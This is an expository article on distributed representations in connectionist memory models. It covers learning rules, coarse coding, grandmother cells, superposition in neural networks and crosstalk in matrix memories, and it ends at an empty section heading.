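# Distributed representations in connectionist memory models and Smolensky's case for subsymbolic cognition

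## Networks, patterns and symbols: the background

Connectionism is an approach to modelling the mind with networks of simple, neuron-like elements that pass numbers to one another. In a distributed representation, such a network represents an item as a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in the patterns of many items. Psychologists and computer scientists used the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to build models of memory in which one set of connections holds many memories at once. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that networks of this kind describe thinking at a level finer than concepts and words, and that the older theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, are good approximations to what happens at that level. In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued instead that the mind does work on symbols and that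 networks at most implement this symbol processing.

### Units, weights and learning

Connectionists call each element a unit. A unit holds one number, its activation, and each connection between two units has a strength, its weight, which may be positive or negative. To find what a unit receives, multiply the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, and add up the products. In the notation of Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that fixed much of the field's vocabulary, the input to unit *i* is

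$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, o_j$$

where *o_j* is the output of sending unit *j* and *w_ij* is the weight from *j* to *i*. In the simplest models this sum becomes the unit's new activation. Other models pass it through a threshold, so that the unit comes on only when the sum is large enough, or through an S-shaped curve that keeps the activation between two limits.

The opening chapter of that work, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, describes a toy network that links the sight of an object to its smell. Four input units represent the sight, and a rose sets them to 1, −1, −1 and 1. Four output units represent the smell. Suppose one of them should be 1 for the smell of a rose, and the weights leading to it are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.25 every time. The four products add up to 1, so the sight of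 the rose gives the unit the right value.

Nobody has to choose those weights by hand. A learning rule is a formula for changing a weight after each experience, and the oldest one goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. In its simplest numerical form, the weight changes in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, a_i\, o_j$$

Here *a_i* is the activation of the receiving unit and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If all four weights start at zero, the rose's pattern is on the input units, the output unit is held at 1, and η is 0.25, then applying the rule once produces exactly the weights above. Applying it again adds the same amounts, so the rose now drives the output to 2, twice what it should be.

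The delta rule avoids this by learning from error. It replaces the activation of the receiving unit with the difference between a target *t_i*, which some teaching signal supplies, and the activation the network actually produced:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - a_i)\,o_j$$

With weights starting at zero, the first step is the same as before because the error is 1. At the next presentation the output is correct, so the error is zero and the weights do not change. (Modellers normally use a much smaller η and many presentations.) Both rules need only information available at the connection or at the unit it leads to. McClelland and colleagues remarked in 1986 that they knew of no theorist who still used the Hebb rule in its plain form, since it can learn a set of associations correctly only if the input patterns do not overlap.

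Many networks also have hidden units, which lie between input and output and are given no target values during training. In another chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's volumes, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams extended the delta rule to these units. Their procedure, back-propagation, passes the output error backwards through the weights and uses each hidden unit's share of the error to adjust its incoming weights.

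### Patterns as vectors

A list of numbers such as (1, −1, −1, 1) is a vector, so a pattern of activation over a group of units is a vector with one entry for each unit. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The dot product of the rose's visual pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1), with itself is 4. The toy network's other object is a grilled steak, whose visual pattern is (−1, 1, −1, 1). The dot product of the rose and steak patterns is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.

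The dot product therefore serves as a measure of overlap. It is large when two patterns agree, zero when agreements and disagreements cancel, and negative when disagreements win. It also grows with the size of the numbers, so a fair comparison has to divide it by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. Michael Jordan's chapter on linear algebra in the same volumes gives the geometry:

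$$\cos\theta = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}$$

where θ is the angle between *v* and *w*. Rose and steak are at 90 degrees to each other, and the word for that is orthogonal. For vectors whose entries average zero, as these do, the same formula gives the ordinary statistical correlation, which is why the memory literature speaks of "uncorrelated" and "orthogonal" patterns almost interchangeably.

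The weighted sum that a unit computes is the dot product of the incoming pattern and the unit's list of weights, so the unit's activation measures how closely the input matches its weights. The output unit in the example gives 1 for the rose and 0 for the steak. If a network has several output units, their lists of weights form the rows of a table, called a matrix, and multiplying a vector by the matrix means taking its dot product with each row in turn. Recall in the early memory models consists almost entirely of this multiplication.

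### One unit for each item, or one pattern

Suppose a network has to represent a rose, a steak and a peony. In a local representation, each has its own unit, so the patterns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair has a dot product of zero. If the network learns something about roses, only the weights leading out of the rose unit change, so its response to peonies stays the same.

In a distributed representation, all three are patterns over the same units. The rose and the steak keep the patterns given above, and the peony is (1, −1, −1, −1), which differs from the rose in one place. No single unit now means "rose". The second unit is at −1 for both flowers and at 1 for the steak. The dot product of rose and peony is 2, half the value for a perfect match. When the network that has learned only about the rose receives the peony's pattern, its output unit goes to 0.5, which represents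 a half-strength smell of roses. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart point out that people call this effect generalization when it helps and interference when it does harm.

Training can also produce distributed patterns that nobody designed. In one demonstration of back-propagation, a network learned to distinguish a block letter T from a block letter C at any position on a grid and in any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a patch of three squares by three. In the most common solution, every hidden unit was on unless part of the letter fell within its patch. A C is slightly more compact than a T, so a T switched off 21 hidden units and a C switched off 20. No single hidden unit detects a T, and the network distinguishes the letters by the number of units switched off across the whole layer.

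Not every connectionist model is distributed. McClelland's encyclopedia entry *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory* describes at length a well-known local model that stores facts about the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has a unit for each man and a unit for each name, age, occupation and so on. Switching on a few properties retrieves the man who fits them, along with the rest of what the network stores about him. If the modeller deletes the connection between a man named Lance and the occupation "burglar", the network still fills in "burglar", because the men most like Lance are burglars. So a memory can retrieve by content and fill gaps by analogy without being distributed, although the local version needs a separate unit for every memory trace. The contrast between local and distributed models is also less clean than the definitions suggest, because, as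 Hinton and the others concede, once activation spreads from a local unit to its neighbours, many units are active under either scheme.

### The symbolic paradigm

Connectionism arrived in a field that already had a theory of thinking. The best-known statement of that theory is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the Turing Award lecture by Newell and Simon (1975), two founders of artificial intelligence. They define a physical symbol system as containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures of physically related symbols, such as symbols placed next to each other. The system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry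 out.

Newell and Simon hypothesized that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They meant that anything with the range of intelligence seen in human action will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if large enough, could be organized to show that intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim that might be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease, a short qualitative law that researchers can use to decide what kind of cause to look for.

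A symbol in this sense is arbitrary. Any symbol can designate anything, and its shape doesn't indicate what it stands for, so the symbol for a rose is no more like the symbol for a peony than like the symbol for a steak. The single units of a local representation are arbitrary in the same way. Unlike those units, symbols can also combine, and Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, make combination the defining feature of the theory they call Classical. The theory holds, first, that mental representations have parts, some simple and some built from simpler ones, and that the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Second, it holds that mental processes apply to representations by virtue of their form.

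Their example is a rule that takes any expression of the form P&Q and writes down P. From "the rose is red and the steak is hot" it produces "the rose is red". The rule applies because the expression has two parts joined by "and", whatever those parts mean and however long and complicated they are. Because the computation depends on form, replacing an expression with an exact synonym can change its course. The theory allows a Classical machine to carry out many operations at once, and Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that it must contain explicitly written rules for everything it does.

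Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, uses the label "symbolic paradigm" for a view he attributes to Newell, Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn. He means the practice of modeling how people perform tasks with programs like those of artificial intelligence, and he deliberately excludes formal theories of grammar. He also observes that the symbols in these models have in practice meant roughly what English words mean, which the definitions above do not require. A model of someone reasoning about coffee, for example, would have a symbol for coffee. In his own proposal, he attacks both this habit and the reliance on rules.

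### From Lashley to the papers of 1988

Researchers were trying to locate memories in the brain before either theory appeared. In 1950 the psychologist Karl Lashley summed up 33 years of this research, much of which involved injuring animals' brains and measuring what they lost. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories are spread out within functional areas of the cortex and that a memory trace is not an isolated path from an input to an output. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes him joking that the evidence sometimes seemed to show that learning was impossible. Hebb had proposed a mechanism in a 1949 book. When one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, he suggested, some lasting change makes it better at doing so.

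Neither Lashley nor Hebb had a working model. McClelland and colleagues credit Lashley with the essence of distributed representation, in the phrase "there are no special cells reserved for special memories", but they think he overstated how interchangeable large regions of the cortex are. They describe Hebb's ideas as speculation about the brain rather than concrete models of processing. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, while most of psychology and artificial intelligence took the serial computer as its guide, James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and David Willshaw, in Christopher Longuet-Higgins's group at Edinburgh, built working models that represented association as arithmetic on vectors and matrices. These models stored a pair of patterns by changing a matrix of weights, and recalled one pattern by multiplying the other by that matrix.

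Hinton and Anderson collected much of this work in a 1981 book. In January 1982, Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton started a discussion group at the University of California, San Diego, expecting to finish a book in about six months. It took four years and was published in two volumes in 1986. Smolensky belonged to the group and wrote two of the chapters alone. The group argued, among other things, that because neurons are slow, the brain can fit only about a hundred sequential steps into the second or so it takes to recognize a word or retrieve a memory. Any account that needs thousands of sequential steps must therefore be wrong about the mechanism.

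The volumes suggest two views of how networks relate to symbolic theories. The chapter on distributed representations recommends viewing them as one way of implementing the symbolic schemes then in use in parallel hardware, rather than as an alternative to those schemes. A page later, it suggests that the symbolic schemes may capture only the coarse features of what the networks do. The two papers of 1988 each developed one of these views. Smolensky wrote when meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had, in his words, "begun to look like connectionist pep rallies", and he built a general theory on the idea that symbolic descriptions are approximate. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that implementation was the only role left for networks, because thought has a combinatorial structure that connectionist representations lack.

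The networks of the 1980s had at most a few thousand units. Some of the newest evidence in the dispute comes from transformer language models, which are far larger. A transformer language model turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a vector, then revises every vector through many layers by mixing in information from other positions. Dot products determine how much each position contributes. Back-propagation adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of them, so that it better predicts the next piece of text, and no designer decides what its patterns of activation will represent.

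## How a pattern over shared units stands for an item

A network that has learned the smell of a rose gives a half-strength response to a peony, because the two patterns agree in three places out of four. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of distributed representations come from this kind of overlap. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart examined both in *Distributed Representations*, the chapter of the 1986 volumes that gave the idea its standard form. They held that units would be shared only within a module, and that the brain would still have separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures.

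### Generalization and new concepts

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A distributed network makes this generalization automatically because the patterns for the two apes overlap. A local network needs an extra mechanism, usually activation that spreads from the chimpanzee unit to its neighbours.

Suppose the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions. A taste for onions now seems peculiar to chimpanzees, and the estimate for gorillas should fall, though perhaps not all the way. Hinton and colleagues get this result by dividing each ape's pattern into a part shared by all apes and a part that distinguishes one ape from another.

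In a small example, one unit stands for the part of the pattern that all the species share, and each species also has a unit of its own. The target is 1 for liking onions and 0 for not liking them. Training on chimpanzees alone with the delta rule gives the shared unit and the chimpanzee unit a weight of 0.5 each, because both are active and get the same correction. Gorillas have only the shared unit in common with chimpanzees, so their output is 0.5. If training then continues on chimpanzees, gibbons and orangutans, with a target of 0 for gibbons and orangutans, the shared weight settles at 0.25, which is now the output for gorillas. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions too, it would have settled at 0.75.

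A distributed network can also represent a new concept without a new unit. In a local network, learning a concept requires a spare unit that already has the right connections, and there may not be one. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others. The probability that a unit is connected to any particular other is 0.01, and to six particular others, 10⁻¹². The chance that any of the million units is connected to all six is one in a million. Defenders of local codes had proposed running the connections through intermediate layers, but this uses up several units for every effective link.

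To store a new item, a distributed network changes many weights slightly until a new pattern over the existing units becomes stable. Choosing the pattern is hard because a random one would have the wrong effects on the rest of the network, and correcting them would take large weight changes that disturb existing knowledge. Ideally, the new pattern is the one that requires the smallest changes. Small changes can also gradually split one stable pattern into two variants, whereas a local network either has a second unit for the new variant or doesn't.

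### The binding problem

Sharing units can make a pattern ambiguous when two items are present at once. For example, a network might represent a dot's position on a plane with two groups of on-or-off units, where each X unit covers one interval of the horizontal axis and each Y unit covers one interval of the vertical axis. Two dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on four units, but dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) would turn on the same four. The pattern doesn't show which x goes with which y. This is called the binding problem, and it also arises when one group of units represents the colours in a scene and another represents the shapes.

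The problem appears even with one dot at a time. Suppose an output unit should come on for (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), but not for (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). The unit's inputs for the two positions that should turn it on add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do its inputs for the two that should leave it off. So if the input exceeds the threshold for both of the wanted positions, it must also exceed it for at least one of the unwanted ones, and no choice of weights can make the unit respond correctly to all four.

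A conventional computer keeps the x and y coordinates of a dot together in one record. A network can keep them together by using one unit for every combination of x and y, which is a local code for positions, but the number of units needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With ten intervals on each axis, two dimensions take 100 units, compared with 20 if each axis is coded separately. Six dimensions, the number Hinton and colleagues give for the features of a short edge in three-dimensional space, take a million units instead of 60. In general, *n* units used this way in a space of *k* dimensions give an accuracy proportional only to the *k*th root of *n*.

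Often a few combinations are enough. Suppose a miniature language has strings consisting of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *f*, and only *wig* and *leg* are words. Units for single letters can't separate the words from the other strings, for the same reason that the X and Y units fail. Units for the pairs *wi* and *le*, with a negative connection from *f*, can separate them, and no unit has to stand for a whole word. It is hard to predict which combinations a task will need, so Hinton and colleagues hoped that learning would find them. They also sketched a way to give each combination of an item and its role its own pattern, which Smolensky later generalized with tensor products.

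O'Reilly, in *Modeling Integration and Dissociation in Brain and Cognitive Development*, adds that a unit that responds only to blue triangles does not help the network generalize to blue squares. In one popular alternative, neurons that represent the same object fire in synchrony. O'Reilly rejects this in favour of units that each respond to many combinations, so that the whole set of active units identifies the right combination.

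### Coarse coding

The following example shows why broad units can be precise. Overlapping circular zones of radius *r* lie at random positions on a plane, and each has a unit that comes on when a dot falls inside the zone. Because each zone spans a range of both x and y, its unit responds to a combination of the two. Accuracy here means the number of different patterns the units go through as the dot moves a standard distance along a straight line.

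The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and the dot crosses two edges for every zone it passes through. It passes through the zones whose centres lie within *r* of the line. These centres fill a strip of width 2*r*, so their number is proportional to both *r* and the total number of zones, *n*. Accuracy in the plane therefore grows as *nr*. With 100 zones of radius 0.2 in a square of side 1, and ignoring edge effects, a dot that crosses the square passes through about 40 zones and produces about 80 patterns, while 100 units with one small cell each would give ten patterns.

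In a space of *k* dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. The length of the cylinder is fixed, while its cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions and so grows as *r* to the power *k* − 1. The accuracy *a* is therefore

$$a \propto n\, r^{\,k-1}$$

Doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Accuracy is also proportional to the number of units, rather than to its *k*th root. Hinton and colleagues suggest that the broadly tuned cells of the visual cortex may pinpoint where a shape is. Others took these cells as a first step towards recognizing a shape wherever it appears.

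The gain comes from using each unit more often. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit of information, while a unit that is on one time in a hundred conveys about 0.08 bits. Enlarging the zones therefore helps only while the units are mostly off. If the scene is crowded, several dots fall into each zone, and many arrangements produce the same pattern. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the spacing between dots that appear together. Within that limit, a coarse code locates a lone dot accurately but is poor at separating close neighbours.

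A further limit is that two nearby points activate almost the same units, so they have almost the same effect on whatever those units feed. This is harmless if the right response to a point is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours, as it nearly always is for spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. If two neighbours need opposite responses, the zones have to be small enough to separate them, and the advantage shrinks.

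### Words, meanings and sparseness

Hinton and colleagues deliberately chose words, which look like the worst case for a distributed code because similar strings of letters often have unrelated meanings. Their three-layer network uses sets of words in place of zones. The bottom units stand for letters in particular positions, and the top units stand for features of meaning. Each middle unit, or word-set unit, turns on for every word in a set defined by spelling, such as all the words with a certain beginning. It then sends input to the feature units for every word in its set. A feature unit turns on only if all the active word-set units send it input.

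The features of the correct word always pass this test, since that word belongs to every active set. A wrong feature passes only if each of the active sets happens to contain some other word that has it. Let *p* be the proportion of words whose meaning includes the feature, *w* the number of words in each set, and *u* the number of sets that each word belongs to. A set contains *w* − 1 words besides the correct one, and the chance that none of them has the feature is (1 − *p*)^(*w*−1). One minus this is the chance that the set sends the feature input by accident. For the feature to come on, all *u* sets must do so, which gives

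$$f = \left(1-(1-p)^{\,w-1}\right)^{u}$$

When each set contains a single word, the code is local and *f* is zero. The results below are for sets of 100 words, with each word in 40 sets.

| Proportion of words with the feature (*p*) | Chance that one set sends input to a wrong feature | Chance that the wrong feature comes on (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.003 |
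| 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.999 |

When features are rare, a single word-set unit sends input to 63% of the features a word lacks, but 40 such units almost never all make the same mistake. When one word in ten has the feature, nearly every set of 100 contains such a word, so nearly every unit sends the feature input whatever the word is, and 40 units are no more informative than one. The word-set units can therefore be quite unspecific, provided that each meaning uses only a small part of the stock of features. In this example, a thousand words that each belong to 40 sets of 100 need 400 word-set units, a modest reduction from the thousand local units otherwise needed.

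The formula leaves out learning and the connections among features that pull a nearly correct meaning into a familiar one. Hinton and colleagues included both in a simulation, training a network on 20 words. Each feature had a 0.2 probability of being present in a meaning. The network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time, and they later damaged it to compare its errors with those of patients. It had 20 word-set units, as many as the words it learned, so the simulation shows that shared units can handle arbitrary pairings of words and meanings, but not that they reduce the hardware needed.

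### The case for local codes

Some psychologists never accepted that the brain represents familiar things as patterns over shared units. Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, argued that neuroscience findings are compatible with local codes for words, faces and objects. A "grandmother cell" is a neuron devoted to one such thing, such as one's grandmother.

*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews recordings from single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus. The recordings come from patients with epilepsy, in whom surgeons implanted electrodes to find the source of the seizures. Some of the neurons respond to one person or place and to almost nothing else tested. One such neuron may fire for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and also for her written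 and spoken name.

In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a 2010 reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland object that no experiment can test a neuron on every item. In one study of monkeys, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces, but it might have responded to others that the experimenters never showed. An estimate from the human recordings that accounts for untested items is that each familiar item activates about two in every thousand neurons of the medial temporal lobe. With a billion neurons there, that is two million neurons for each item, and each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 items. By the 1986 definition, this is a sparse distributed code.

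Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, reports a test on a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. Each unit responded to about 50 words. The unit for DOG, for example, responded most to DOG but also somewhat to LOG, FOG and JOG. So a neuron's responses to many items don't show that it represents many items. Plaut and McClelland read the localist claim as being about where the knowledge lies. If a word has one unit, then removing that unit removes the word, and recording a neuron's activity can't test whether this is the case.

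The false alarms of real neurons are harder to explain this way. A neuron that fired for Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not for the rest of the cast. Another fired for an airplane and for Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*, though an actor doesn't resemble an airplane the way DOG resembles LOG. When experimenters taught patients new pairings, the response to the newly paired item came as fast as the response to the original one in about half the cases. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this to mean that the neuron's own tuning had changed, and not that activation had spread from one dedicated neuron to another, as a defender of local codes could argue.

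Even the starting point is in dispute. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, a 2025 study of 3,173 neurons, found that they respond to objects within a region of a space of visual features, which is close to coarse coding. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar claim about faces, also from 2025, because that experiment showed each picture only once and counted weak responses. They also argue that the neurons responded too late, after 438 milliseconds, for their activity to reflect visual analysis. (Quian Quiroga is one of the discoverers of concept cells.)

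Plaut and McClelland also raise the more basic problem of what counts as one thing. A person eats a particular piece of toast only once, so no neuron can already stand for it. A unit for toast in general would not distinguish kinds of toast that sometimes need telling apart. If every piece gets its own unit, recognizing the next piece depends on many units together, so the knowledge is distributed after all. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that the grandmother cell theory was only ever about familiar categories. On his account, there may be a unit for tulips at the top of the visual system, while the look of a particular tulip depends on which neurons are active at all levels. For the same reason, he dismisses a well-known experiment in which monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces and a pattern over about 200 neurons identified each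 face. This position is coherent, but it leaves everything except the recognition of familiar categories to distributed codes.

Both sides agree that networks can learn selective units. When Bowers and his collaborators trained networks to hold several words at once, some units learned to respond to a single word, such as *cot*, and they became more selective as the task got harder. Overlapping patterns would have blended, as in the problem of the two dots. Plaut and McClelland never claimed that representations must be dense. They think tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs lead to many active units, and arbitrary tasks lead to few.

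### More features than units

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network. Those who do often call the units neurons, and they call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested one explanation for such neurons, that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French, and each feature has its own pattern, or direction, over the units. The activity of the layer is the sum of the patterns of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Connectionists had long called any such sum superposition, but the newer literature mostly keeps the word for cases with more features than units.

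The toy model compresses a list of feature values *x* into a smaller number of hidden units *h* and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix *W* is the pattern for one feature, and *W*ᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The list *b* contains one constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make *x'* match *x*, giving more weight to errors on more important features.

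With five features and two hidden units, what the network stored depended on how often the features were absent. When they were always present, the network represented the two most important features as perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden units.

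*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a smaller case, worked out in full. Two features, each 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, share a single unit whose activation is *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. ReLU(*h*) is the reading of the first feature, and ReLU(−*h*) is the reading of the second. Both readings are right unless the two features are present together, when they cancel and both are read as absent. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected number of errors is 2*p*². Giving the unit to one feature and always reading the other as absent gives *p* expected errors. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 0.01 it cuts the errors by a factor of 50. A linear readout, which can only multiply and add, recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

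Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The network then recovers a feature exactly when it is present alone, because its crosstalk with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. If all three are present equally, their patterns add up to zero, and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input. Coarse coding fails in the same way when dots are crowded together. However, the zones of a coarse code group similar points, so their overlap helps generalization, whereas features in superposition may have nothing in common. In the toy model the overlap is a drawback, but a tolerable one because the features seldom occur together.

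*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that when only a few features are active at once, the number that a layer can represent, and that a linear readout can recover, grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues collect bounds on how wide the layer must be for different readouts. The required width grows roughly as *k*² for a linear readout that must work for every combination of *k* active features, and roughly as *k* for a more elaborate search for the sparsest explanation. Computing new features takes more neurons than storing them. For certain families of yes-or-no functions, a layer of *m* neurons can store exponentially many results, but a network of that width and fixed depth can compute only about *m*²/log *m* of them.

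How much superposition trained networks contain is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that polysemantic neurons are common in language models, as their account predicts, but said it was "very unclear" what would carry over from toy models. The inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition has since come to look weaker, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are still only two of them. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity.

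There is more direct evidence for parts of networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of one of Anthropic's language models, traces the modern idea to earlier work on word vectors. Arora and colleagues proved in that work, under a simple model of how text arises, that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly the sum of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each occurs. Other researchers have found that language models' errors fall as the models get wider, about as superposition predicts, but they counted each word-piece as one feature and looked only at the models' output layers.

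*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis for the inner layers of large language models. The methods that extract readable features from these layers don't settle the question, because they can extract such features even where there is no superposition. No one has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model's neurons comes from a shortage of units and how much comes from rotation or chance during training.

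## How many items are stored in one set of weights

A distributed memory superimposes patterns in its weights as well as in its activity, because the weight changes for all the stored patterns add up in the same connections. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, call the set of weight changes from one experience its memory trace. A trace lets the network rebuild a pattern from a fragment, though it isn't a copy of the pattern. The number of traces that fit into one set of weights depends on the learning rule and the method of recall, and can be found with a short calculation for the simplest memory.

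### Storage and recall in a matrix

Let each pattern be a list of *N* values, one per unit, and let every value be 1 or −1. To store *K* patterns, the memory multiplies each one by itself and adds up the results:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} p^{\mu}\,(p^{\mu})^{T}$$

Here *p*^μ is pattern μ, written as a column, and the *T* turns it into a row. A column times a row gives a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the product of the pattern's *i*th and *j*th values. The weight between two units is therefore the number of patterns in which they agree, minus the number in which they disagree, divided by *N*. This is the Hebb rule, applied once to each pattern with a learning rate of 1/*N*.

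To recall pattern ν, put it on the units and multiply it by the matrix:

$$W p^{\nu} = p^{\nu}\,\frac{p^{\nu}\cdot p^{\nu}}{N} \;+\; \sum_{\mu \neq \nu} p^{\mu}\,\frac{p^{\mu}\cdot p^{\nu}}{N}$$

The dot product of a pattern with itself is *N*, so the first term is exactly the stored pattern. The remaining terms, called crosstalk, are the other stored patterns, each weighted in proportion to its overlap with the pattern on the units.

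McClelland and Rumelhart's smallest example is a module of eight units, each connected to all the others. It learns two patterns:

- A = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)
- B = (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1)

A and B agree in four places and disagree in four, so their dot product is zero and multiplying A by the matrix returns A with no crosstalk. In the simulation, ten presentations of A raised the size of the module's response to it from 0.5 to 0.7, because the connections now reinforced the input. When B first appeared, the module responded as if all its weights were zero, since the effects of A's trace cancelled out. Ten presentations of B then left the response to A unchanged.

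If we replace B with a pattern C that agrees with A in six of the eight places, the dot product of A and C is 6 − 2 = 4. This is half of eight, so recall of A returns A + ½C. The result is 1.5 times A's value in the six places where the patterns agree and 0.5 times A's value in the other two. Every sign is still right, so units that keep only the sign of their input would recover A perfectly. But a few more patterns like C can cause errors. If the memory holds A and three such patterns, all of which differ from A at the same unit (and each at one other unit of its own), the shared unit receives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 times its proper value, so its sign is wrong.

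### Crosstalk among random patterns

For larger memories, theorists usually assume that a coin toss decides every value in every pattern. The dot product of two such patterns is a sum of *N* random values of 1 or −1. Its standard deviation is √*N*, or 1/√*N* after division by *N*. At any one unit, *K* − 1 of these overlaps add up with random signs, so the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about

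$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{N}}$$

This leaves out connections from a unit to itself, as most models do. The correct signal at each unit has size 1, so a unit is wrong only when the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds 1. With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, σ is 0.315, so crosstalk of size 1 is 3.18 standard deviations from the mean. If the crosstalk is normally distributed, the chance that it opposes the signal and exceeds 1 is about 0.0007. On average, 0.7 of the 1,000 units are wrong after one multiplication, and about half the patterns are recalled without error.

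| Patterns stored in 1,000 units | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Chance that a unit is wrong | Average number of wrong units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.000003 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.0007 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.012 | 12 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.057 | 57 |

The error rate depends almost entirely on the ratio of patterns to units. Doubling the units doubles the number of patterns the memory can hold at a given accuracy but quadruples the number of connections.

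### Learning from error

McClelland and Rumelhart trained their module with the delta rule instead of the Hebb rule. The target for each unit is the external input it receives from the pattern, *e_i*, which the internal input from the other units should match:

$$\delta_i = e_i - \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_i\,a_j$$

Without self-connections, the Hebb rule gives a weight of size 0.25 to every pair among the six units where patterns A and C agree. The two units where they differ also get a weight of size 0.25 between them, and the connections between the two groups get zero. When A appears, each of the six receives 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 from the rest, while each of the two that distinguish A from C receives only 0.25. Repeated training with the delta rule, starting from zero, lowers the weights among the six to 0.2 and raises the weight between the distinguishing pair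 to 1, so every unit receives 1. McClelland and Rumelhart saw the same effect in larger simulations, where a connection grows strong if only one other unit can predict a given unit and stays weak if many can.

The delta rule also has a limit, called the linear predictability constraint. Over the whole set of patterns, the external input to each unit must equal some weighted sum of the activations of the other units. Repeated exposure to the patterns will produce weights with this property if they exist, but no amount of training helps if they don't. For random patterns, the delta rule allows far more storage than the Hebb rule, up to about *N* patterns in *N* units.

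Some very small sets of patterns violate the constraint. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) discuss one with three units and four patterns: (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Any two values determine the third, which is minus their product. But each pair of units agrees in two patterns and disagrees in two, so the Hebb rule leaves every weight at zero, and the delta rule can do no better. McClelland and Rumelhart recommend changing the code so that the representation of each aspect of an item depends on its other aspects. This is similar to the solution to the binding problem, which used units that respond to combinations.

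### Recall as settling into a stable state

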